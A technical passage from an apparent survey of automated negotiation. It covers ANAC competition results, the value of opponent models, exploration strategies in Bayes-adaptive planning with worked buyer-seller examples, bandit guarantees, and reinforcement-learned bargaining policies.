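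In the 2024 competition, each agent knew both utility functions but had to estimate its opponent's reservation value. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, report that 21 teams took part, with deadlines between 10 and 10,000 rounds and no penalty for delay. Most entrants waited until the last moment to act. To estimate the reservation value, CARCAgent used curve fitting and linear regression, NayesianNice used Bayesian learning, and AgentRenting2024 used neural networks.

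The final scores that ANAC (2024) published include the agents' own gains and Nash optimality, which measures how close deals came to the Nash bargaining outcome. That outcome maximises the product of the two parties' gains.

| Agent | Nash optimality | Agent's own gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shochan | 0.885 | 0.405 |
| UOAgent | 0.867 | 0.404 |
| AgentRenting2024 | 0.865 | 0.394 |
| NayesianNice | 0.878 | 0.333 |
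| CARCAgent | 0.881 | 0.313 |

Shochan won on both measures. Aydoğan and colleagues single out the way it adapts to the negotiation problem. It concedes gradually, instead of waiting for the last moment, when the opponent would gain more from a concession than Shochan would lose. CARCAgent had the second-best score for Nash optimality but came eighth out of ten finalists for its own gains. The competition didn't score the estimates themselves, so we can't tell from its results whether the agents with the best estimates got the best deals.

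Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025), a centre agent negotiates with several edge agents, one after another, and its reward depends on the combination of deals. For example, a buyer who needs 10 units would have 3 too many if it bought 6 from the first seller and 7 from the second. Agents don't know their opponents' preferences, and an agent's final score is the average of its results as centre and as edge.

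*ANL 2025* (ANAC, 2025) lists RUFL and SAC Agent as joint winners and UFunAtAgent as third. *Automated Negotiation League 2025* (Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag, 2025) includes a description of RUFL, which combines planning with a simple concession forecast. RUFL first looks ahead through the remaining negotiations to estimate the value of each possible deal. It then rejects all the opponent's offers until the last step, fits a curve to the estimated values of those offers, and proposes a deal with the value the curve predicts for the deadline.

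Suppose the opponent's offers are worth 0.20 to the agent at the start, 0.25 halfway through and 0.35 after three quarters of the time. A curve of the form 0.20 + k·t^β passes through these points if β is 2.71 and k is 0.327, so the agent should ask for about 0.53 at the deadline. Like Williams and colleagues' method, the curve predicts future offers in terms of the agent's own utility. Fitting it takes less computation because it has only two unknowns, but it assumes that the opponent's concessions depend on time alone. It also gives no measure of uncertainty, so the agent has no basis for choosing a safety margin.

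SAC Agent used reinforcement learning, so two quite different approaches shared first place. The method chosen for the centre role probably mattered most. The nine finalists below the top three averaged between 0.36 and 0.65 as the centre agent, but all scored between 0.07 and 0.10 as an edge agent.

Entrants in the 2026 Automated Negotiation League (ANL) had to mislead their opponents while still getting a good deal. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), an agent's score is its gain from the deal plus a share of one extra point. Each agent submits an estimate of the other's utility function, and the organisers calculate the fraction of all outcome pairs that it puts in the right order, using Kendall's rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agent's fraction is *a* and the opponent's is *b*, the agent gets a/(a + b) of the point. With 0.8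 against 0.5, it gets 0.62 and the opponent gets 0.38. An agent can therefore gain by modelling its opponent well or by making itself hard to model. On the leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), which isn't the final ranking, ChangAgent led with 5,154 points, ahead of AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092.

### Whether better models earn better deals

The extra point in 2026 rewards accuracy directly. In most negotiations, an accurate model is useful only if it leads to better decisions, so researchers need two kinds of measure. Accuracy measures compare the estimate with the truth, for example by average squared error or by the fraction of pairs ranked in the right order. Performance measures cover outcomes such as the agent's utility, how often it reaches a deal, how long that takes, and how close the deal is to Pareto optimal.

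To measure what a model is worth, an experimenter should change only the model and keep the rest of the agent fixed. Comparing an agent that has no model with one that knows the opponent's true preferences would also show how much there is to gain from modelling. In *Measuring the performance of online opponent models in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2012) compared a selection of models to find out when they help in real-time negotiation. They analysed how performance depends on the negotiation setting, and found that some techniques that had received little attention did well.

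Other evidence suggests that an agent can do well without modelling its opponent. De Jonge's 2022 strategy, MiCRO, ranks the possible deals from best to worst for itself and moves down the list only when the opponent makes a new offer. It performed about as well as most leading strategies, or better. This may be because the usual test problems are too simple for modelling to make much difference. In the competition's 2024 supply-chain league, where programs running factories negotiate with many partners at once, several entrants modelled their opponents, but the winners of both tracks did not, according to Aydoğan and colleagues.

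A more accurate opponent model does not always bring the agent more profit, because most errors concern offers that the agent will never make. Suppose there are 100 possible deals and the agent would propose only the ten that are best for itself. The 100 deals form 4,950 pairs, of which only 45 lie within those ten. A model that reverses all 45 and orders every other pair correctly is 99% accurate, but the agent then proposes the deal that the opponent likes least of the ten. If the model instead orders the 45 correctly and guesses the rest, it is only about 50% accurate, but the agent proposes the deal that the opponent likes most of the ten. ChargingBoul requires even less accuracy from its frequency model, which only has to place one offer above or below 0.6.

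The direction of an error matters too. Suppose the buyer of the bicycle, who will pay up to 100, has one offer left and the seller's limit is 70. If the buyer estimates the limit at 75 and offers that, the buyer gains 25. An estimate of 68 is closer to the truth, but the seller refuses an offer of 68 and the buyer gains nothing. Theoretical results can bound the reward lost to a model error in the worst case, but the average size of the error doesn't determine the loss. If the forecast includes its own uncertainty, the buyer can reduce the risk of refusal by offering a little more than the estimate.

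A more accurate model may also take longer to compute. Suppose two programs exchange offers ten times per second, or 3,600 times in six minutes. If a better model adds 0.4 seconds to each exchange, they complete only 720. In the last five seconds, when many opponents concede, the agent gets 10 exchanges instead of 50. Williams and colleagues limit this delay by making a new forecast only once per window. The 2024 and 2026 leagues set their deadlines in rounds instead of seconds, so a slow model doesn't reduce the number of offers an agent can make in them.

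## When a worse offer is worth making for what it teaches

A buyer values a part at 100 euros and wants to buy one from the same seller in each of N rounds. The seller's cost is fixed at either 35 or 55, and the buyer believes it is 35 with probability *p*. The buyer considers offering 60 or 40. We assume for now that the seller accepts any profitable offer, so a low-cost seller never refuses 40 to make its cost look high. The seller will then accept 60 whatever its cost, and the buyer gains 40. An offer of 40 gains the buyer 60 if the seller's cost is 35. If the cost is 55, the seller refuses, and the buyer gains nothing that round but learns the seller's cost.

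With only one round, offering 40 earns the buyer 60*p* on average and offering 60 earns 40, so the buyer should offer 40 only if *p* is above 2/3.

With N rounds, the buyer can offer 40 once and use the answer in every later round. If the seller is cheap, the buyer gains 60 in all N rounds. If not, the buyer gains nothing in the first round and 40 in each of the other N − 1. The trial therefore beats offering 60 throughout if

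60N·p + 40(N − 1)·(1 − p) > 40N,

which simplifies to p · (20N + 40) > 40, or

p > 2/(N + 2).

| Rounds | The trial pays if p is above | Total without a trial | Total with a trial, if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 40 | 18 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 80 | 64 |
| 10 | 1/6 | 400 | 432 |

With ten rounds left, the trial is worth making even though it will probably fail. If the buyer makes the trial at all, it should do so immediately. The buyer learns nothing about the seller's cost when the seller accepts an offer of 60, so waiting leaves *p* unchanged and leaves fewer rounds in which to use the result.

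For a safe gain *g* and a larger uncertain gain *G*, the same steps give p > g/(g + N(G − g)). If the purchases have no fixed end but each round's gain is worth δ times the previous one's, 1/(1 − δ) replaces N. A buyer who discounts each round by a tenth should therefore behave like one with ten rounds left.

### Putting the belief into the plan

A certainty-equivalent planner misses this opportunity for the same reason that it never tries a demand of 7 in the demand game. It compares 60*p* with 40 in every round, so it needs *p* to be above 2/3, whatever the value of N. With *p* = 0.3 and ten rounds, it gives up 32 euros. According to lecture notes from the Technion, a rule that always takes the action with the best average so far can have losses that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Under the best rules, losses grow only with the logarithm of that number.

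The Bayes-adaptive MDP corrects the plan by adding the belief *b* to the state. Its Bellman equation is

Vₜ(s, b) = maxₐ Σ p_b(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′, s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′, b′)],

where p_b averages the transition probabilities over the belief, and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen s′. A certainty-equivalent planner uses the same average but puts *b* where b′ should be.

For the two sellers, the state is just the number of rounds left, *n*, and the belief *p*:

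Vₙ(p) = max { 40 + Vₙ₋₁(p), p · [60 + Vₙ₋₁(1)] + (1 − p) · Vₙ₋₁(0) }.

A buyer who knows the seller's type gains 60 per round from the cheap seller and 40 from the other, so Vₙ(1) = 60n and Vₙ(0) = 40n. With two rounds left and p = 0.6, offering 60 is worth 80, and offering 40 is worth 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 40 = 88. In a single round, offering 40 would be worth only 36, compared with 40 for offering 60.

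The equation has no separate term for exploration. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the agent takes the action with the highest expected total, which already includes the gains from acting on what it learns, so it does not have to choose between exploring and exploiting. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, points out that even the best plan of this kind earns less than an agent with full knowledge would. For example, when p = 0.3 and N = 10, a buyer who knew the seller's type would gain 460 on average. The plan gains 432, and the difference of 28 is the expected cost of the trial, a 70% chance of losing 40. The plan is also best only on average over the buyer's belief. If cheap sellers are much rarer than the buyer thinks, the same calculation will lead the buyer to make trials that lose money on average.

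The two-seller problem is easy because the only possible beliefs are *p*, 0 and 1. With a table of counts, every reply produces a new belief. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives the number of reachable combinations of state and belief after *t* steps as |S|ᵗ, if every state can follow every other. In the demand game, each round has 81 possible pairs of demands, so three rounds have 531,441 possible histories and ten rounds have about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Guy and colleagues' certainty-equivalent plan needed only 65,610 terms for ten rounds. Some histories lead to the same counts, which reduces the number of distinct beliefs most when the table is small. If the opponent ignored the past, the table would need only one row, and the 3.5 billion possible sequences of ten replies would produce only 43,758 different sets of counts.

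The agent can't get around this by learning the value of each belief from experience, because it may rarely or never hold the same belief twice (*Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, 2012). According to *Learning is planning* (2012), even choosing an action within a small margin of the best one at every step is intractable, but a method can often choose such actions efficiently if it is allowed to fail on a limited number of steps.

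### Simpler rules, applied to the two sellers

Designers therefore use simpler rules. The table shows what each would gain on average in ten rounds with the two kinds of seller.

| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent planning | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Random trials in 10% of rounds | 387 | 400 | 413 |
| Optimism | 384 | 432 | 480 |
| Thompson sampling | 385 | 419 | 470 |
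| Value of perfect information | 400 | 400 | 480 |
| One-step lookahead | 400 | 432 | 480 |
| Full Bayes-adaptive plan | 400 | 432 | 480 |
| Knowing the seller's type | 420 | 460 | 500 |

Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. With ε = 0.1 and two possible offers, the buyer tries offering 40 in about one round in twenty until it knows the seller's type. It has only a 40% chance of making this trial within ten rounds. The trial may also come too late, since with p = 0.3 it is worth making only if at least five rounds remain. The buyer also keeps making random offers after it has learned the type, which cancels the benefit. If it stopped making them once it knew the type, it would gain 403.

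*CoupVisor* (2026), on a card game of bluffing, describes two refinements. The agent can reduce ε over time, or it can favour actions with higher estimated values by choosing each with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the estimated value and τ, the temperature, controls how much the agent experiments. With τ = 10 and one-round gains of 40 for the better offer and 18 for an offer of 40, the buyer would offer 40 about 10% of the time. Randomness also helps, according to *CoupVisor*, because an opponent can work out a fixed rule and exploit it. For example, a seller who knows that the buyer always offers 60 after a refusal has a reason to refuse 40.

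An **optimistic** agent acts as if the most favourable model that still fits the evidence were true. The buyer assumes that the seller's costs are low, offers 40, and switches to 60 after a refusal. This matches the best plan when *p* is above 1/6, but the rule doesn't depend on *p*, so the buyer would make the same trial at *p* = 0.01 or in the last round. The losses grow with the number of favourable possibilities. If the buyer also thought the seller's costs might be low enough for offers of 10, 20 and 30, it would be refused three times before offering 40, and would lose 120 euros. A designer can write optimism into a language model's prompt as well as into a formula.

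A milder form adds a bonus to actions that the agent has seldom tried. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes a bonus of β/(1 + n), where *n* is the number of times that action has been observed before. If the reply to 60 is certain and earns no bonus, the buyer offers 40 when 18 + β is more than 40, which requires β above 22. With β above 80, it would repeat the offer after a refusal, even though the first refusal had already shown that the seller would not accept it. The guarantee for this method uses β = 2H² for a plan of H rounds, or 200 for ten rounds. At 200, the buyer would offer 40 at least four times to a seller who always refuses.

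Another bonus in the same survey depends on how uncertain the agent still is. With p = 0.3, the gain from offering 40 is either 60 or 0, with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 27.5. Adding one standard deviation to the mean raises the offer's value to 45.5, so the buyer tries it. The bonus then falls to zero because the result removes the uncertainty.

**Thompson sampling.** The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief and acts for that round as if it were true. With p = 0.3, the buyer has a 30% chance of offering 40 in each round until it learns the type, and then it stops making trials. More promising trials happen sooner, which is not the case under ε-greedy. But the rule ignores the deadline. In the last round, a buyer who is still uncertain offers 40 with probability 0.3, although offering 40 is worth 22 euros less than offering 60.

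*Knowledge is reward* (2021) identifies another weakness of Thompson sampling. The method takes only actions that would be best in some fully known situation, so it never takes any other action, however informative. Suppose the buyer could pay 10 euros for a reliable report on the seller's cost. With p = 0.3 and ten rounds, buying the report and then making the right offers is worth 450, against 432 for the trial. The sampling buyer never buys it, because it acts as if it knows the seller's type, and a buyer who knew the type would never pay for the report.

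**One-step value of information** can mean either of two calculations, which give different answers here. In one-step lookahead, the agent considers how the next reply would change its belief and assumes the belief stays fixed after that. An offer of 60 leaves the belief at 0.3 and leads to a total of 400, while an offer of 40 moves it to 1 or 0 and leads to a total of 432. One-step lookahead is exact in this example because a single reply to the offer of 40 settles the belief.

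One-step planning fails when the first reply reveals nothing. Suppose a cheap seller refuses the first offer of 40 but accepts the second or any later one, and the buyer gives both types even odds. Two trials are worth 0.5 × 540 + 0.5 × 320 = 430, which is more than the 400 the buyer gets without them. A one-step planner evaluates only the first trial, which costs 40 and leaves its belief unchanged, so it never begins.

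The other calculation comes from Dearden and colleagues. They take the long-run value of each action under each hypothesis and calculate how much the agent would gain by learning the action's true value. The agent adds this gain, the value of perfect information, to the action's average value. With p = 0.3 and ten rounds, the long-run averages are 432 for opening with 40 and 454 for opening with 60. The second figure is too high because the calculation under each hypothesis treats the buyer as knowing the type from the second round on.

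Opening with 60 has an expected value of 454, and opening with 40 has an expected value of 432. If the seller is cheap, which has probability *p* = 0.3, opening with 40 is worth 600. This is 146 more than 454, so the formula adds 0.3 × 146 = 43.8 to the value of opening with 40. If the seller is expensive, opening with 60 is worth 400. This is 32 less than 432, so the formula adds 0.7 × 32 = 22.4 to the value of opening with 60. The totals are 475.8 for 40 and 476.4 for 60, so the buyer offers 60. In this example, the method never opens with 40 when *p* is below 1/3, no matter how many rounds remain. The formula raises the value of offering 60 for information that this offer can't provide.

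The agent can simulate the negotiation instead of working through every possible belief. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning, in which each simulation draws one hypothesis from the current belief and keeps it to the end. The agent records the average result for each sequence of actions and replies. In the two-seller example, 30% of the simulations use a cheap seller and 70% an expensive one. Only an expensive seller refuses 40, so the averages after a refusal reflect the updated belief without any use of Bayes' rule.

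The method finds the best plan with enough simulations, but a few may not be enough. A simulated trial followed by the right offers earns either 600 or 360 euros, with a standard deviation of 110. After 100 such simulations, the average has a standard error of 11, well below the 32-euro difference between the two plans. After ten, the standard error is 35, so the buyer could easily choose the wrong plan. In tests on several simulated problems, the method did better than Thompson-style sampling, the value-of-information rule and the count-based bonus.

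### When the trial changes the opponent

An opponent may remember a trial offer as well as respond to it. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) cites Carmel and Markovitch (1999) for the point that taking occasional random actions does not account for the risk of influencing the other party in unintended ways.

*Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) combined a learned model of the opponent with an exploration strategy, and found that exploring could significantly improve the agent's results. *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998) made exploration more careful by replacing the single model with a distribution over several. The agent looks ahead and values each action by how much it adds, in the long run, to the agent's earnings and to its knowledge of the opponent. The algorithm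 finds a nearly optimal exploration strategy for a given distribution. Carmel and Markovitch found that this worked better than other ways of exploring in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

That game shows why looking ahead matters. In each round, both players cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the opponent always cooperates with probability *p*, and otherwise cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects for good. One defection reveals the type. If the agent defects in the first of N rounds, it earns 5N against the first type and 5 + (N − 1) against the second. The cautious alternative is to cooperate until the last round and defect then, which earns 3(N − 1) + 5 against both. The early trial is better only if

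5N·p + (N + 4)(1 − p) > 3N + 2,

which is p > 1/2 for any N above 1. With the two sellers, more rounds made a trial easier to justify. Here they don't, because the opponent's retaliation lasts as long as the benefit would have. An agent that defects at random to learn about this opponent will sooner or later provoke the retaliation, whatever the odds.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, model an agent with beliefs about both the rules of the game and the other players' strategies. The state includes whatever history those strategies react to. An action's value in the Bellman equation therefore depends on its immediate reward, what the agent learns from it and how it changes the other players' behaviour. Solving the equation exactly is generally infeasible, so they tested one-step lookahead and a version of the value of perfect information.

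In one test, two copies of the same learner played a game with shared payoffs, each choosing from three actions. Two of the matching pairs of actions earned 10, the safe pair earned 2, and mixing up the two good pairs lost 20. Optimistic methods settled on a pair worth 10 in almost all of their 30 runs, but incurred large penalties along the way. The one-step learner settled on such a pair in only 14 runs and on the safe pair in the other 16. With a discount factor of 0.95, both Bayesian learners still accumulated more discounted reward than the optimistic ones. Discounting later rewards less would favour the optimistic methods, since earning 10 instead of 2 makes up for one 20-point loss in three rounds.

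When Chalkiadakis and Boutilier raised the penalty to 100, the Bayesian learners with good prior information chose the safe pair in about three-quarters of their runs and again earned more than the others. But with a penalty of 20 and a discount factor of 0.75, a general-purpose learner did better than the Bayesian value-of-information method. Both players in these games always receive the same payoff, so there is no conflict of interest as there is in bargaining. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Loftin, Saha and colleagues, shows that optimism can waste the learner's time in games of pure conflict.

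### Guarantees against an unknown but fixed opponent

The methods above start from a belief about the opponent. If the agent has no reasonable belief but will negotiate with the same opponent many times, it can instead test whole policies and estimate how well each performs, with a margin of error. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems in which exactly one sequence of actions and events leads to each state. A negotiation has this form if the state is the complete record of offers and replies. The opponent must also be stationary and must not react to earlier negotiations.

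The starting point is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. A standard solution, UCB, picks the option with the highest upper bound, which is its estimated value plus a margin that shrinks with more data. Treating each negotiating policy as an option seems to create far too many options to try. If a buyer can make three offers, each at one of nine prices, and the seller only accepts or refuses, there are 91 possible situations in which the buyer must choose. That gives 9⁹¹ policies, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶.

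But the same negotiation has only 1,548 possible endings, and policies share them. A policy that opens with 40 and follows with 60 and one that repeats 40 both depend on how often the seller accepts an opening offer of 40. Every negotiation that opens with 40 therefore provides data for both. The value of a policy is the sum, over the endings it can lead to, of

(probability of reaching that ending) × (reward at that ending).

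The agent estimates only the probabilities, because Shah and colleagues assume that it knows the rewards. That assumption is reasonable in bargaining, where the agent knows what each deal is worth to itself.

With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin for a policy is

√( 8 · ln(1/δ) / 3m ),

where *m* is the number of negotiations that tested its least-tested ending and δ is the accepted chance of error. UCB-T, their version of UCB, plays the policy with the highest upper bound in each negotiation. They prove that its regret over T negotiations is at most a constant times the sum, over the endings that some worse-than-best policy can lead to, of

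Z · D/d² · ln T + ln P.

Z is the number of endings and P is the number of policies. For each ending, *d* and D are the smallest and largest amounts by which the worse policies fall short of the best one. Regret grows only with the logarithm of T, but halving *d* quadruples the first term if everything else stays the same.

A second algorithm, LUCB-T, stops once it has found a policy that, with a chosen probability, is within a chosen margin of the best. The table shows how many games it needed in Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker, for a margin of 0.05 and a probability of 95%. Ordinary LUCB treats every policy separately.

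| Game | Policies | LUCB | LUCB-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cards | 64 | 473,000 | 2,170,000 |
| Five cards | 1,024 | 7,947,000 | 3,637,000 |

Sharing data hurt performance with 64 policies, partly because the theoretical margins are wider than necessary, but it halved the number of games needed with 1,024 policies. Shah and colleagues also tested larger games: Leduc poker, with 144 states, and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves and 10 to 20 million states per player. The opponent followed a fixed policy close to a Nash equilibrium. With simplified margins, UCB-T had lower regret than two methods from the poker literature. UCT, a popular tree-search method without comparable guarantees, did better than UCB-T on smaller problems.

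None of these games is a negotiation, and they take far more rounds than most bargaining partners would tolerate. With hypotheses about the two types of seller, the buyer needs only one refusal of 40 to tell which type it faces. Without them, it has to keep testing until the margin for 40 falls below 0.4, the scaled gain from offering 60. That takes about 50 refusals at an error level of 5%, and more at the levels needed for the proof. The guarantee is useful for programs that trade thousands of times on the same terms, but not for a buyer with ten purchases to make.

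### Why trial offers are expensive in bargaining

Repeated purchases suit experiments because the buyer can use what one round reveals in the next. In a single sale, an accepted offer ends both the bargaining and the learning. This rules out binary search, the most efficient way to find an unknown number. If a seller's limit could be any of 64 prices, binary search would find it with six yes-or-no questions, each halving the range. But a buyer who starts in the middle will probably have to buy at that price, and it is then too late to benefit from learning that the seller would have taken less. To learn a low limit without overpaying, the buyer has to start low and raise the offer after each refusal.

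Each refusal takes time. In a single sale with two offers left and no cost of delay, trying 40 and then 60 is always at least as good as offering 60 at once. If a round's delay reduces the gain to δ times its value, the trial pays when 60p + 40δ(1 − p) is more than 40, or

p > 2(1 − δ)/(3 − 2δ).

With δ = 0.9, the threshold is 1/6, the same as for ten repeated purchases. With only one offer left, the buyer needs *p* to be above 2/3 again.

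Language models that don't know the other side's limit tend to open with offers that cannot succeed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) analyses 1,600 simulated negotiations and finds that 66% of uninformed buyers' opening offers, and 71% of uninformed sellers', were beyond the opponent's true limit. When both sides knew the limits, the figures were 5–7%. The uninformed agents then conceded more, but their last offers were still more favourable to themselves than those of fully informed agents. The models may have been exploring, but an extreme opening can also pull the other side's expectations in the agent's favour, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

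Concessions are also hard to withdraw. Many protocols require each offer to be better for the opponent than the last one. A buyer can then raise its offer from 40 to 60 but not lower it again, so it has to test low prices first. Even without such a rule, a seller who has heard an offer of 60 will not believe that a later offer of 40 is the buyer's limit.

Finally, a trial offer tells the opponent something about the agent. Suppose the expensive seller refuses 40, notices that the buyer comes back with more, and from then on holds out for 70. The buyer's gain in each later round falls from 40 to 30. The trial now pays if

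60N·p + 30(N − 1)(1 − p) > 40N, or p > (N + 3)/(3(N + 1)).

With ten rounds, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.39. The higher threshold never falls below 1/3, however many rounds remain, so a buyer with p = 0.3 should not make the trial.

### Putting a price on information

In these examples, information is valuable because it improves later offers to the same seller. *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* (Buron, Ductor and Guessoum, 2016) considers agents that value information for use in future negotiations. A curious agent wants to learn about its opponents, a secretive agent wants to reveal as little as possible about itself, and an uncurious agent cares only about the price. A curious agent may therefore negotiate without much interest in the good. Buron and colleagues worry that this gives curious agents an advantage that drives others away from bargaining.

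They express the value of information as a shift in the reservation price. For a buyer who starts with a limit of π, the utility of a deal is

π · Δ − price,

and the utility of ending without a deal is π · (Δ − 1). Δ is always 1 for an uncurious buyer. After the buyer has made *k* proposals, Δ is logₙ(n + k) for a curious buyer and the inverse of that for a secretive one, where *n* is a constant. With π = 100, n = 100 and k = 100, the curious buyer will pay up to 115, and a failed negotiation is worth 15 to it. The secretive buyer will pay only 87, and a failure costs it 13. The curious buyer gains from dragging out the negotiation even if it never buys anything, while the secretive buyer tends to leave early.

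The formula counts proposals but does not account for what they reveal or whether the agent will use that information. For the buyer with two possible sellers and p = 0.3, knowing the seller's type is worth 28 euros with nine purchases left and 6 euros with one left. A more accurate estimate of the information's value would depend on the number of future deals and how much the information could change the agent's offers.

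Buron and colleagues propose three changes to the protocol. A trusted third party first collects both reservation prices and allows bargaining only if a deal is possible. The parties can then make only a limited number of proposals, 500 in the experiments. If they fail to agree, the sale still goes through. The buyer pays its declared reservation price, the seller receives its own, and the community keeps the difference, which would be 45 if the declared prices were 100 and 55. Both parties therefore have a strong reason to agree on a price themselves.

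Buron and colleagues simulated these changes, averaging the results for each setting over 10,000 random draws. Welfare here means the agents' average utility, including the value they put on information.

| Change to the protocol | Uncurious agents | Curious agents | Secretive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching only | Doubles | Falls by a sixth | Goes from negative to positive |
| Limit on proposals only | Falls by 10% | Falls by 10% against uncurious agents, rises by 10% against secretive ones | Loss shrinks by 9% |
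| All three | Quadruples | Falls by a sixth | Positive, about three times the size of the original loss |

Much of the protection comes from matching, which prevents negotiations that could only have revealed information. A limit on proposals is a poor defence by itself, because more negotiations then end without a deal and curious agents keep what they learned without giving anything in return. The size of these effects depends on the assumed formula, which makes a failed negotiation good for curious agents and bad for secretive ones.

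The matching stage can also reveal information. Buron and colleagues show that their rules discourage a buyer from declaring a limit above its true one, but not from declaring one below it. The buyer who values the part at 100 could declare a limit of 40. The third party would then allow bargaining only if the seller's cost was 35, so its decision would reveal the seller's type before the buyer made an offer. If the buyer can declare a new limit after a rejection, it loses less from this test than from a refused offer.

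## Reinforcement learning of negotiation policies

An agent that plans its offers with a model needs probabilities for the opponent's replies and enough computing time to look ahead. An agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning needs neither while it bargains. It plays many practice negotiations beforehand, usually against simulated opponents, and adjusts its policy based on the outcomes. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis chose this approach in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) because they wanted their agent to learn what to do next rather than to predict how the negotiation would change.

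### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. This is an estimate of how much the agent will earn in total if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as it can. When the action brings a reward *r* and leads to state s′, the agent updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor.

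Suppose the buyer of the bicycle, who will pay up to 100 and has two offers left, estimates that offering 75 now is worth 10 and that the best last offer is worth 11. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.15. If the buyer offers 75 and the seller refuses, the estimate for that offer becomes 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 11 = 10.15. If the seller accepts, the buyer gains 25 and the negotiation ends, so the estimate becomes 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 25 = 12.25.

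In the earlier example, the seller accepted 75 with probability 0.3. The update doesn't contain this probability, but it still affects the result because about 30% of the updates move the estimate towards 25. The rest move it towards the value of the last round, which is 12 once the buyer has learned it correctly. On average, the updates balance when the estimate is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 12 = 15.9, the value that backward induction gave.

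With α fixed at 0.15, however, the estimate keeps varying around 15.9 with a standard deviation of about 1.7, no matter how long the buyer trains. Offering 85 is worth only 1.5 less than offering 75, so the buyer would sometimes prefer the wrong offer. Designers can avoid this by lowering α during training.

### Where the opponent model is hidden

The learned value of 15.9 combines the seller's habits with the buyer's own gains, and the buyer can't separate the two. If the buyer's limit fell from 100 to 90, a buyer who knew the acceptance probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 could immediately switch to offering 75 both times, but one who had only the learned values would have to train again.

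The choice of training opponents also acts as a model. Suppose the buyer trains against the two kinds of seller from earlier, half relaxed and half strict, and its state records which offers the seller has refused. After a refusal of 75, the learned value of offering 85 settles at 10.7, which is 15 times the probability of 0.71 that Bayes' rule gave. The buyer learns the right response to the refusal without computing a belief, and the proportions of sellers in training serve as its prior.

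If 90% of real sellers are strict, that prior is wrong. The trained buyer still offers 75 and then 85, gaining 10.2 on average, when offering 85 twice would gain 12.8. A designer could correct a Bayesian agent by changing one probability, but the trained buyer needs more training.

### Learning how much to demand

A table with a row for every possible history of offers would be far too large, so *RLBOA* (Bakker, Hammond and colleagues, 2019) reduces each offer to its utility for the agent and sorts the utilities into ten bins. The state combines the bins of each party's last two offers with one of five stages of the negotiation, which gives 50,000 combinations. The agent can open in any bin. After that, it moves its demand up one bin, down one bin or keeps it in the same bin.

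The agent uses Q-learning only to choose a bin of offers, which sets how much it demands. It then uses a frequency model to pick the offer in that bin that the opponent seems to like best. By a fixed rule, it accepts any offer worth at least as much as the one it was about to make. In training, it took a random action 10% of the time.

Bakker and colleagues tested their agent on six negotiation problems, with between 256 and 46,656 outcomes, against four opponents. Two opponents based their concessions on elapsed time, and the other two played versions of tit for tat. Against the time-based opponent that conceded late, the agent needed about 40,000 negotiations to settle on a policy. That policy scored an average of 0.88 across the six problems, 0.41 more than random offers.

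When a single policy faced all four opponents, it beat random offers by more than two standard deviations in 39 of 48 settings. It earned nothing in four settings, all of which involved a tit-for-tat opponent and a problem in which the parties' interests conflicted strongly. The agent had learned to stay near its highest demand, which works against opponents that concede with time, but a tit-for-tat opponent does not concede until the agent does.

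The agent was tested against the same four opponents it trained with, so these results don't show how it would perform against new ones. Random offers were also an easy benchmark. Bakker and colleagues note that the best response to a time-dependent opponent is generally to keep demanding the maximum and wait, a strategy that a designer could easily program by hand.

### Networks that fill in a template

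Sorting utilities into bins discards detail. Actor-critic methods avoid this by replacing the table with two neural networks. The actor maps the state to an action, which can be any number in a range, and the critic estimates that action's value. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated values. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one pair of networks for making offers and another for accepting them. The networks learned to exploit opponents that conceded with time and to cooperate with some that reciprocated.

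It is hard to tell from a neural network's weights why it accepts an offer. Bagga and colleagues wanted strategies that people could read, so their networks fill in a template that divides the negotiation into phases and lists possible tactics for each. The networks take as input the time and statistics such as the best, average and latest value of the opponent's offers. They output the length of each phase, the tactics to use in it and the parameters of those tactics.

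For one problem, about organising a party, the learned acceptance rule had two phases. In the second, which began after 3.6% of the available time, an offer had to pass a fixed threshold and also reach the 0.64 − 0.10*t* quantile of the offers received so far, where *t* is time measured from 0 to 1. Halfway through, an offer therefore had to be at least as good as 59% of those the opponent had already made.

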